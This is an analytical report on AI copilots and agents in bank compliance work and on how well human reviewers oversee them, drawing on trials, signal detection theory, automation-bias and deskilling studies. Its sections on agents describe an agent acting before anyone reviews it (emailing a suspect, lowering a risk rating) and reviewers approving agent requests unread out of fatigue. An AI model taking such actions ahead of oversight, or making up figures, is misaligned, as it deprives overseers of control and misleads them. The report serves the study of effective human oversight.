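Guarding against errors of commission can make errors of omission more likely. OCBC's language model receives only the ten most influential of about 280 features behind each score and is told to cite nothing else. This discourages invention but keeps the other 270 or so features out of the explanation. Across 400 cases, the 15 most influential features overall accounted for only about 46% of the total influence. Much of what drives the scores may therefore never reach the analyst, although the ten features chosen for an individual case could account for a larger share of its score.

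Evaluators at the bank scored three language models from 1 to 5 on 20 confirmed mule cases. The bank chose the model that scored 4.20 for factual accuracy and 2.90 for completeness over one that scored 3.65 and 3.30, accepting less complete explanations in exchange for more accurate ones. This was a reasonable choice, as the chosen model was also much faster and the runner-up was more prone to making up figures. The comparison included no innocent customers, so it can't show whether the explanations leave out reasons to clear someone.

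Demonstrations tend to hide this weakness because the audience judges one output at a time. *The Checking Problem* (2026) proposes four criteria that an AI tool should meet before a regulated firm puts it into production, three of which cannot be observed in a single output. The *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) addresses the same gap. It is designed to mark down outputs that look correct but are incomplete or hard to trace, which ordinary question-and-answer tests would score higher.

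### Benefits and errors in recent trials

The measured benefits are large enough to explain why firms want these tools. OCBC ran its system live for one month with three analysts, who confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules. With monthly alerts up from 211 to 302, that means about 269 confirmed mules a month instead of 129, and 33 false alarms instead of 82. Analysts told Zhang and colleagues that the written explanations helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible and pointed out warning signs they didn't usually monitor. An earlier version had shown them charts of the features, which took too long to interpret.

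The scoring model probably produced most of this gain, since it selects the cases and the language model only explains them. The explanations may also have raised the 89% a little, because analysts read them before confirming the alerts. The bank did not assign cases at random to the old and new systems, and the share of confirmed alerts does not account for mules that neither system flagged.

Other copilots track regulatory change by comparing new rules with a firm's policies. *Designing for Artificial Intelligence in High-Risk Domains* (2025), a case study presented to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, treats the design of one such tool as a balance between efficient automation and necessary human oversight. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) reports results for another, which a financial institution ran alongside its manual process from October 2025 to January 2026. Analysts confirmed 1,127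 (90.7%) of the policy gaps the tool flagged, and it found an estimated 96% of the real gaps. In a separate study, 12 analysts processed 96 regulatory updates both by hand and with the tool. With the tool, they later settled at 15 minutes per update, about three times as fast as by hand.

The analysts knew when they had help, which may have affected their pace. A parallel run is still a good way to look for omissions, because people working by hand may find gaps that the tool missed. The 96% figure is less certain than the 90.7% figure because a gap that both the tool and the analysts overlook is not counted. The tool was also less reliable on rules with many references to other rules, so the institution required analysts to review its serious findings on those rules.

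A study of court work suggests that a copilot can save time without making people less thorough. When a defendant doesn't respond to a claim, a court may give a default judgment, and someone has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without one and took 24% to 34% less time. They raised fewer false objections, and there was no evidence that they missed more real defects. The task may suit a copilot unusually well because reviewers check each file against set requirements, such as proof that the debtor agreed to the debt, which makes missing evidence easier to notice than in an open-ended investigation.

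Huyut's sanctions test also found large savings in review work, but the language models missed some listed people whom a simple rule based on birth dates caught. The rule sent 298 innocent customers on for further review, whereas the three models sent 206, 86 and 7. Before the test, Huyut had registered a safety standard under which a model could miss at most two percentage points more listed people than the rule. All three models passed, but only because of a mistake in how 21 synthetic customers were constructed, which Huyut discovered and published. With those customers excluded, the rule missed nobody for whom the software had raised an alert. The models missed 1.6% to 2.2%, and the test could not show that any of them stayed within the two-point margin. The model that sent on only seven innocent customers also missed the fewest listed people. No person reviewed the models' decisions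 in this test, so a bank would be relying on its reviewers to catch these misses.

The largest trial provides the least evidence about accuracy. In the first half of 2024, the Digital Transformation Agency made Microsoft 365 Copilot available to over 7,600 staff in more than 60 Australian government agencies. According to FST Media's *Govt reports on efficiency gains post Microsoft Copilot trial*, 69% of them noticed that they finished tasks faster, 61% thought the quality of their work had improved, and 86% wanted to keep the tool. Information Age's *Govt flags challenges of Microsoft Copilot AI trial* reported that the evaluation estimated a saving of around an hour a day for some tasks.

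Lamchek and Trieu's interviewees had more mixed views. Most thought the risk of misinformation was low because they used the assistant for things they could easily check, such as summaries of meetings they had attended. For other tasks, some found that correcting the output was more trouble than doing the work themselves. One warned that an inexperienced colleague could waste a lot of time on a convincing but invented answer to a technical question. Time spent checking is easy to overlook when measuring productivity. *The Checking Problem* points out that even well-known controlled studies of AI and productivity measured what the tools produced but not how much work it took to check.

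### More cases, tidier files and shared errors

A firm can use the time a copilot saves to check each alert more thoroughly or to review more alerts. A reviewer who works seven hours a day and spends 15 minutes on each alert can review 28 a day. If the copilot halves the time per alert, the firm can keep the daily quota at 28 and have the reviewer search beyond the summary, or raise it to 56. Firms are usually under pressure to choose volume. In a speech covered in ETV Bharat's *RBI Guv Asks Banks To Build Meaningful Human Oversight* (2026), Sanjay Malhotra, governor of India's central bank, gave the example of AI letting each relationship manager serve more customers. Lamchek and Trieu warn against using AI to justify giving more work to officials who are already overloaded, because judgement takes time. One of their interviewees could imagine staff with hundreds of emails to answer sending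 the AI assistant's replies without reading them.

A copilot also makes files look alike. Without one, a hurried decision often leaves a short, vague note, which gives an auditor a reason to reopen the case. With one, every closed alert has the same headings and fluent paragraphs, even if the reviewer barely read them. Consistency is valuable, and *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists it among the benefits of AI support for investigators. But it probably also makes a careless decision harder to spot from the file, though this is inferred from how the drafts are produced and has not been measured.

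The effect on conversations between colleagues is less certain still. An analyst puzzled by the bakery might once have asked a colleague who happened to know the owner. If the copilot supplies a plausible explanation first, the analyst has less reason to ask and may miss what the colleague knows. There is little direct evidence for this. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), a speaker cited a study in which team members collaborated less well after they began using Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, but a voice assistant is very different from a compliance copilot. A copilot can also start conversations. In Australia, the agencies set up groups in which staff exchanged tips on using the tool, although they did not discuss the cases there.

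Shared vendors can spread an error beyond one firm. Malhotra called this "herding" and feared that one bias could persist across the whole system if a handful of vendors supplied the banks. Suppose a sanctioned person applies to three banks whose copilots each miss 2% of such people. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three miss this person is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or eight in a million. If all three banks use the same model on the same records and it always makes the same mistakes, the chance is 2%. Each bank still misses 2% of sanctioned applicants on average, but anyone missed by one bank is now missed by all three if they apply to each.

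Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. Huyut's models failed for different reasons: one treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, another mostly treated spelling variants as different names, and the third often gave answers that contradicted its own assessment. This suggests that using different models has some value, but it doesn't prove that they missed different people. A shared vendor also has an advantage, since it can correct an error for all its customers at once. But it has to learn of the error first, and an omission that doesn't show in any bank's file may take a long time to discover. Malhotra's warning is a forecast, not a report of an actual case.

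### When the copilot becomes an agent

An agent could reduce some omissions because it can follow a lead. After reading "sale of flat, Lisbon", it might check whether the bakery's owner had ever declared a property, and find the branch manager's note. It can also search far more records than a person can. *AMLBench* (2026) tests an agent's ability to trace funds in 24 real cryptocurrency incidents, over up to 50 rounds of queries and decisions. The largest case, at the exchange Bybit, involves about 2.62 million transfer records. No reviewer could read them all, so thorough human reading isn't a realistic alternative.

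Each query depends on how the agent interpreted the previous results. If every round had a 98% chance of being right, errors were independent and the agent never corrected itself, only about 36% of 50-round investigations would be free of error. Agents can correct themselves, so that figure is pessimistic, but an early mistake can still misdirect the rest of the investigation. In *AMLBench*, the software also condenses the agent's working text once it reaches 200,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes). A detail lost at that point is missing from both the agent's later reasoning and its final report. A reviewer would have to go back through the investigation log to find the loss.

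Delegation can remove other checks too. One of Lamchek and Trieu's interviewees described connecting a language model to the system for personnel requests, so that a conversation would start a process that used to begin with a form. Forms are tedious, but they include administrative controls, which the firm would have to rebuild elsewhere.

The timing of the human check matters most, because an agent's actions can take effect before anyone reviews them. If an agent emailed the bakery's owner to ask for the contract of sale, the email could warn a launderer that the bank was suspicious, and a later review could not undo that. A forged contract might then lead the agent to lower the bakery's risk rating. If the monitoring software uses that rating to set its thresholds, the bakery's later transfers would raise fewer alerts, so the reviewer might never see them.

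## What a human reviewer can and cannot catch

When a copilot recommends closing an alert, the reviewer has to judge whether this is one of the few closures that are wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses human oversight as this kind of detection task, using signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer can tell a signal from background noise. At the alert desk, the signal is a wrong closure and the noise is the thousands of correct ones.

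### Sensitivity and criterion

The hit rate, H, is the share of the copilot's misses that the reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct closures that the reviewer reverses. Neither means much alone, because a reviewer who escalated everything would catch every miss and also reverse every correct closure. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into two other numbers, which Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, define as follows:

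- Sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1. By symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

The theory assumes that each case looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Suspicion follows a bell curve for correct closures, and another of the same width for misses, centred at a higher level of suspicion. The reviewer reverses every closure that looks more suspicious than some cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, so it measures how different misses and correct closures look to the reviewer. The criterion is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with a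 high criterion needs a lot of evidence to overrule the copilot.

Suppose the reviewers in the running example catch 40% of misses and reverse 1% of correct closures. Then z(H) is about −0.25 and z(F) about −2.33, which gives a sensitivity of 2.07 and a criterion of 1.29. The table compares them with two other groups of reviewers who each catch 70%:

| Reviewers | H | F | d' | c | Misses caught, of 20 | Wrong reversals |
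|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40% | 1% | 2.07 | 1.29 | 8 | 93 |
| More suspicious | 70% | 6.1% | 2.07 | 0.51 | 14 | 565 |
| Better at telling cases apart | 70% | 1% | 2.85 | 0.90 | 14 | 93 |

Telling reviewers to be more careful will probably make them like the more suspicious group, who catch six more misses but make about 470 more wrong reversals. To make them like the group with higher sensitivity, the bank has to give them better evidence or more skill. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies these measures to AI models that check other models' work, points out that a single accuracy score can't distinguish the two changes.

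Reviewers who see only the summary can't distinguish a correct closure from a miss that depends on a record the copilot didn't retrieve, such as the branch manager's note. For these misses, H equals F and d' is zero. If 10 of the month's 20 misses were of this kind, a reviewer who reverses 1% of closures would catch almost none of those 10 and would have to catch about 79% of the other 10 to reach 40% overall.

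### The price of finding a rare miss

About 20 of the copilot's 9,330 monthly closures are misses. If reviewers catch 40% of misses (H) and wrongly reverse 1% of correct closures (F), they catch 8 misses and make 93 wrong reversals. At six minutes a case, the reviews take 933 hours a month, which is the work of nearly seven full-time people and about 117 hours for each miss caught.

The review makes the decisions less accurate. The copilot alone gets 20 of these closures wrong. The reviewers miss 12 of those errors and wrongly reverse 93 correct closures, which leaves 105 errors. Only about one reversal in 13 is right, so reviewers who see the results of the fuller investigations will mostly learn that they should have trusted the copilot.

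When the copilot improves, reviewers spend more hours on each miss they catch. Suppose it now misses only 5 of the 200 alerts that deserve escalation, and the reviewers work exactly as before. They catch 2 misses, still make 93 wrong reversals and still spend about 930 hours. Each catch therefore takes about 466 hours, four times as many as before. The bank is much better off, since only 3 misses get through instead of 12, but that gain comes from the better copilot, and the review contributes less than it did.

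Whether the review is worthwhile depends on the harm on each side. Let p be the share of closures that are misses, M the harm that catching one miss prevents, R the harm that one wrong reversal does, and T the cost of reviewing one case, all in the same unit. Review reduces total harm when:

p × H × M > (1 − p) × F × R + T

Suppose in the example that a wrong reversal takes two hours to investigate. The right-hand side is then 1,119 hours for the month, and review is worthwhile if each catch prevents harm equivalent to more than about 140 hours of staff time. With the improved copilot, the threshold is about 559 hours. A serious laundering case may well exceed both figures. But M includes only harm that the catch prevents, so it is small if the investigators who receive the case are too busy to act on it. R can also be larger than two hours, for example if an innocent customer can't use an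 account while the bank investigates.

This condition matches the one in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that reviewers can introduce their own errors, and say that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the reviewer is, and whether the available interventions work.

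Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar threshold from a model of checking time. In his worked example, a checker takes five minutes on average to find an error when there is one, repairing it takes ten minutes, and a missed error takes ten hours to fix later. Checking saves time only if more than about 0.85% of the tool's drafts are wrong. The copilot's error rate on closures, about 0.21%, would fall below that threshold, although ten hours understates the harm of missed money laundering. Lijo leaves out wrong reversals, and including them would make checking even less worthwhile.

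His model also predicts that a reviewer who knows the tool's true error rate and checks just enough will check less as the tool improves, and so will let through the same share of errors as before. Fewer errors escape only when the tool becomes good enough not to check at all. A bank that buys a better copilot and gives its reviewers less time per case may therefore get faster work of the same quality. Lijo tested some of the model's other predictions, but on AI reviewers, so the evidence doesn't yet extend to people.

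The bank also has to know p, the error rate, which nobody can determine by inspecting the copilot. In Lijo's example, a firm would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

### When deference is rational

Reviewers who rarely overrule a copilot are not necessarily biased. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best criterion for deciding that a signal is present depends on how common the signal is, how sensitive the observer is, and how serious each kind of error is. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person working with an alarm system should use two criteria, requiring less evidence of a signal when the alarm has sounded than when it hasn't. A copilot's "close" is informative in the same way, so a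 reviewer should need stronger evidence to escalate after reading it.

The example allows a rough check on how much deference is reasonable. With a sensitivity of 2.07 and one miss in 467 cases, the reviewers' criterion of 1.29 is best if a miss does about 32 times as much harm as a wrong reversal. If the bank thinks a miss is 100 times as harmful, the best criterion is about 0.74. The reviewers would then catch 12 misses instead of 8 and make about 350 wrong reversals. If the bank disciplines reviewers for wrong reversals but never finds out about the misses they overlook, it pushes them away from the criterion it wants.

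### Automation bias, anchoring and rarity

A reviewer can miss an error that was visible on the screen for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. Fatigue and loss of skill develop over time, whereas automation bias, anchoring and a low prevalence of errors can affect a fresh and competent reviewer.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or the absence of a warning, over contrary evidence. A reviewer with this bias might read that the bakery's owner rents her home, notice that this doesn't fit the sale of a flat, and close the alert anyway because the copilot recommended it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a well-known review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) that covered aviation, medicine and military work. The review attributed such errors to how people divide their attention, since they look less at something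 when they think a machine is monitoring it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes anchoring as a greater readiness to agree with an AI system's decision when people see it before forming their own. Anchoring doesn't require any special faith in machines, so a tip from a colleague could have the same effect. A bank could remove the anchor, and so separate anchoring from automation bias, by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has written down a view. If the reviewer then abandons a well-founded view on seeing the word "close", automation bias is the likelier explanation.

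Reviewers would miss some rare problems even without a copilot, because people looking for something rare say "no" more often and overlook a larger share of the cases that are there. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners both show this effect.

#### Experiments on recommendations

Benk and Miller gave 290 people in the UK a series of word puzzles. In each puzzle, they judged whether a particular theme was present among 16 words. One group had no help. Three groups saw recommendations from GPT-4, which were right 70% of the time. One of these groups saw only the recommendations, one also saw explanations, and one also had tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendations.

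All three groups who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their criterion for saying so was lower than the unaided group's by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, 0.34 with an explanation added and 0.21 with the exploration tools. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group in their criterion. Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that measured only accuracy would have found no significant effect. People with the exploration tools but no recommendation took about 49 seconds per puzzle, against 29 for those with only a recommendation.

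Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection, because people who knew more about the task were more sensitive but showed the same shift in criterion. Their sample is too limited to support that conclusion, since the participants were members of the public who varied in knowledge of word puzzles. Each person also saw only 20 puzzles, so the estimates of sensitivity are rough. The shift was towards saying "yes, there is a theme", so the result is no basis for predicting which way a copilot that nearly always recommends "close" would move a bank's reviewers.

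In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions first alone and then with a language model, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician and the model disagreed, a citation supporting the model's answer made the physician more likely to adopt it, whether or not the model was right. The share who switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one rose from 34% to 77%, but the share who kept a right answer when the model was wrong fell from 92% to 35%.

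These figures imply that citations made the physicians worse at telling good advice from bad. Without a supporting citation, they accepted 34% of correct advice and 8% of wrong advice, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0. With one, they accepted 77% and 65%, and sensitivity fell to about 0.35. The physicians themselves judged which citations supported the answer, so supporting citations were not randomly assigned, and the questions that had them may have differed in other ways. The pattern still suggests that a source link can increase a reviewer's trust in advice more than it helps them judge whether the advice is correct.

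Other medical results are mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases both with and without AI help. Their accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 observations (0.6%), and they clearly adopted a wrong AI answer in only 12 (0.2%).

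Those percentages are reassuring about the total harm, but they are a weaker measure of how well reviewers catch errors. The 0.2% is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in 0.4% of observations, pathologists adopted half of its errors, but if it was wrong in 10%, they adopted one in 50. Any claim about automation bias should therefore be based on the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers adopted.

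Speed can be another symptom of over-trust. In a study Lijo recounts, Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose one task for management consultants because it looked ordinary but the AI model handled it badly. On this task, consultants with the model finished faster than those without it and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Over-trust could explain this, but Lijo notes that the consultants may instead have judged the stakes too low to justify much checking. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't vary the stakes or tell participants how often the model failed.

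#### Experiments on rarity

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students knew in advance how many cancerous cells to expect. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

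Adding people did not help at that level of rarity. Epping and colleagues combined seven judgements of each image by majority vote, and the group missed slightly more cancerous cells than a typical individual. This is because when each person catches fewer than half of the cases, a majority vote catches even fewer. Three reviewers at the alert desk with a hit rate of 40% and independent errors would catch 35% of misses by majority vote, or 7 out of 20, and make about 3 wrong reversals. If any one of them could escalate a case, they would catch about 16 misses but make about 277 wrong reversals and take three times as many hours. Adding reviewers can therefore raise or lower the hit rate, depending on how their opinions are combined. Real reviewers' errors will also overlap, since rarity biases them all in the same direction.

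Part of the problem is reversible. In a field experiment, 290 people labelled cell images on DiagnosUs, a platform where they compete for prizes. A fifth of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. These were mixed with images that had known answers, on which people received feedback. When a fifth of the feedback images were cancerous too, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. A bank could try something similar with planted test cases.

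Epping and colleagues also had some of the labellers give probabilities instead of a yes or no. In the groups whose feedback was mostly healthy cells, the majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells. The average of nine probabilities, after a statistical correction for the tendency to guess too low, missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. The correction can't add information about an image, so the labellers must have had the evidence but set too high a threshold for calling a cell cancerous. For a desk that faces rare events, recording how doubtful a reviewer was about a closure could therefore be more useful than recording only the decision.

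None of the participants in these experiments had a copilot, and a miss at the alert desk is almost 50 times rarer than a cancerous cell was in the 10% condition. The experiments establish the direction of the effect, but any figure for an alert desk would be an extrapolation.

### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

A reviewer may also have to notice that a recommendation is unfair, even when it looks accurate. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or taken part in a lending game, and the professionals'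 pay depended on how well their chosen applicant had done.

One group of 460 professionals chose without AI. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those given the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

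The warning did not detectably change how much people followed the advice. Users of the discriminatory AI were as likely to follow it as users of the fair one. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

But Gaudeul and colleagues describe the main pattern as algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore automated advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. So people can resist a system most of the time and still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction across thousands of choices changes who gets hired.

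They also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, but their data support this only in a weak sense. Personal preferences about gender and nationality affected choices to about the same degree in all three groups, so the AI neither reduced nor increased their influence.

The experiment tested error detection only indirectly, because nobody asked the professionals to look for discrimination and the pay rewarded performance. Someone who noticed the bias and followed the AI anyway would look the same in the data as someone who didn't notice. That may be realistic, since in follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said that they represented their employer's interests and would not challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. In sociotechnical terms, the pay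 scheme was part of the oversight system and worked against it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, calls for a move from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI bias.

### When people and AI do better together

A firm that keeps a reviewer usually hopes that the reviewer and the AI tool together will outperform either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

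On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. The combination showed losses on average in decisions between fixed options, such as "close" or "escalate", and a small gain, which could have been due to chance, in tasks that involved creating something.

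Two tasks from the same set of experiments, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the division:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The figures allow a rough test if we assume that people and AI make errors independently and that people keep any answer the AI agrees with. In the bird task, people would have picked the right side in about 86% of disagreements, compared with about 61% if they had always trusted their own judgment. In the hotel review task, they would have picked the right side in about 60% of disagreements, compared with about 70% if they had always deferred to the AI. In some versions, people also saw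 descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of case, which may have helped them choose.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analyzed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set, and found the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse by 0.35 than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, even though the tools were more capable than those in the earlier experiments.

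In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better, both against people alone and against the better of the two, when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone in the newer analysis, but the earlier one found no such effect, and the physicians' response to citations shows how explanations can backfire. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these associations as hypotheses, because studies that divide the labour may differ in other ways. AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors.

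A 2026 clinical trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, fits the average. Doctors who used AI for either a first or a second opinion diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that they did better than the AI alone. For a hospital that will not let software diagnose patients unsupervised, the improvement over doctors without AI may still be the result that matters.

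At the alert desk, the copilot alone escalates 180 of the 200 alerts that deserve it and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, a sensitivity of about 2.93. After human review, the totals are 188 and 583, equivalent to a sensitivity of about 3.11, so the copilot and reviewer together separate the two kinds of alert slightly better than the copilot does alone. But the bank could also reach 188 by setting the copilot to escalate more readily. If the bell-curve model holds, the copilot would then escalate about 834 harmless alerts, 344 more than now. Investigating the extra 344 at two hours each would take 688 hours, compared with the 1,119 hours it takes to read every closure and investigate the wrong reversals.

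On these figures, adjusting the copilot is cheaper than reviewing every closure. If reviewers needed only three minutes a case and stayed as accurate, review would be slightly cheaper. Review also helps more when the copilot misses cases because it lacks evidence. Changing the threshold would not give the copilot the branch manager's note, but a reviewer who can search the branch's records, or who knows that the bakery's owner rents her home, might catch what the copilot could not.

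## How attention and skill change with use

In the alert desk calculations, reviewers always catch 40% of the copilot's misses. That rate may not last, because months of checking a mostly correct copilot change how closely reviewers look and how much they know. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this happens to people who supervise automated plants and aircraft.

### Bainbridge's ironies

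Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described designers who think human operators are unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so they need more skill than normal, but automation has removed the routine work that kept them in practice.

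Operators need two kinds of knowledge to take over. The first is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, which they build up by acting and seeing the results, and recall easily only if they use it often. The second is knowledge of what the process is doing now. Operators who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but an operator who suddenly has to take over has no time to. At the alert desk, the equivalents are knowing what a bakery's payments normally look like and knowing this bakery's records.

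Another irony is that firms install automation because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can follow, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. A copilot's written explanations are easier to follow than a control system's calculations, but they can look just as acceptable when the copilot has missed an important record.

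Bainbridge argues in a five-page paper that attention and skill will decline. The paper reports no experiment of its own, so it can't establish how fast they decline.

### Too few errors, too many requests

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare signals over time. A new reviewer may check each summary against the payment records. But when the copilot is right day after day, checking seems to achieve nothing, and the reviewer gradually does less of it. Mistakes seldom come to light, because a wrongly closed alert rarely comes back. When the copilot does miss something, the reviewer reads the page without noticing the discrepancy.

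A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case and works seven hours a day sees one of the copilot's misses about once every seven working days. At a hit rate of 40%, the reviewer catches one about every 17 working days. With the improved copilot, which misses only 5 alerts a month, the reviewer would catch one roughly every three months.

Bainbridge cites experiments that Mackworth published in 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She adds that making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A form that requires a reason for every closure could fail in the same way.

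The half-hour limit may not apply directly to people who review alerts. Mackworth's subjects had to watch continuously for a signal, whereas a reviewer makes a decision every few minutes and can pause between cases. A reviewer's attention may therefore decline more slowly, although even people who are fresh miss a larger share of signals when those signals are rare.

Approval fatigue develops when people receive too many requests for permission. An AI agent may make several in one job. Suppose an agent investigated all 10,000 of the month's alerts and asked for permission three times on each. At two minutes per request, reviewers would need 1,000 hours to handle all 30,000. Approving a request takes one click, while refusing it means reading the details and holding up the work. After hundreds of harmless requests, a reviewer may start to approve them unread. The bank could reduce the number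 of requests, but if almost all the remaining ones were harmless, the reviewers would again be watching for something rare.

Mitchell and colleagues support their account of approval fatigue partly with practitioners' reports. They also cite a post in which Anthropic, an AI developer, presents a new mode for its coding agent as a safer way to skip permission requests. These sources show that developers recognise approval fatigue, but they don't measure how many harmful actions people approve because of it.

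Supervising AI can also be tiring. In *Harvard Business Review*, Bedard and colleagues (2026) use the term "AI brain fry" for mental fatigue from supervising AI rather than using it. Hitachi Research Institute's *AI's Impact on Risk Management* reports their finding that productivity fell and more people left their jobs when employees had to monitor several agents at once. Neither outcome measures how many errors the employees missed. An older study by Ephrath, which Bainbridge describes, comes closer to measuring this. The system performed worse with computer assistance because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

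### Losing practice, or never getting it

Rest can restore attention, but lost skill takes practice to recover. When a copilot gathers all the evidence, reviewers stop searching the bank's systems themselves. Over time they may forget which system holds the branch notes, or what an ordinary bakery's payments look like. They are then less able to question the copilot's summaries and have more reason to rely on them.

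A bank manager who saw only the number of reversals might not notice that reviewers were losing skill from lack of practice. Suppose their sensitivity fell from 2.07 to 1.5, while they still reversed 1% of correct closures. They would catch about 4 of the month's 20 misses instead of 8, but total reversals would fall only from about 101 to 97.

Skill can also decline more slowly through changes in staffing. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. At an alert desk, junior analysts learn what is normal by working through ordinary cases. If the copilot takes over those cases and the bank stops hiring juniors, fewer people will learn to review the hard ones.

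Suppose a desk has seven reviewers, loses one a year and needs three years to train a replacement. If it stops hiring, the juniors already in training can fill the gaps for three years, so the freeze seems harmless. From the fourth year the desk shrinks. If the bank starts hiring again at the end of that year, the desk will be three people short by the time the first new reviewer is ready. The bank could recruit from other banks, but only if they had kept training people. This argument is inferred from how people learn the job, and the figures are invented to illustrate only the delay.

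### Evidence from colonoscopy

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after using it. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), concerns a procedure in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted in Healthcare in Europe, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

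Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

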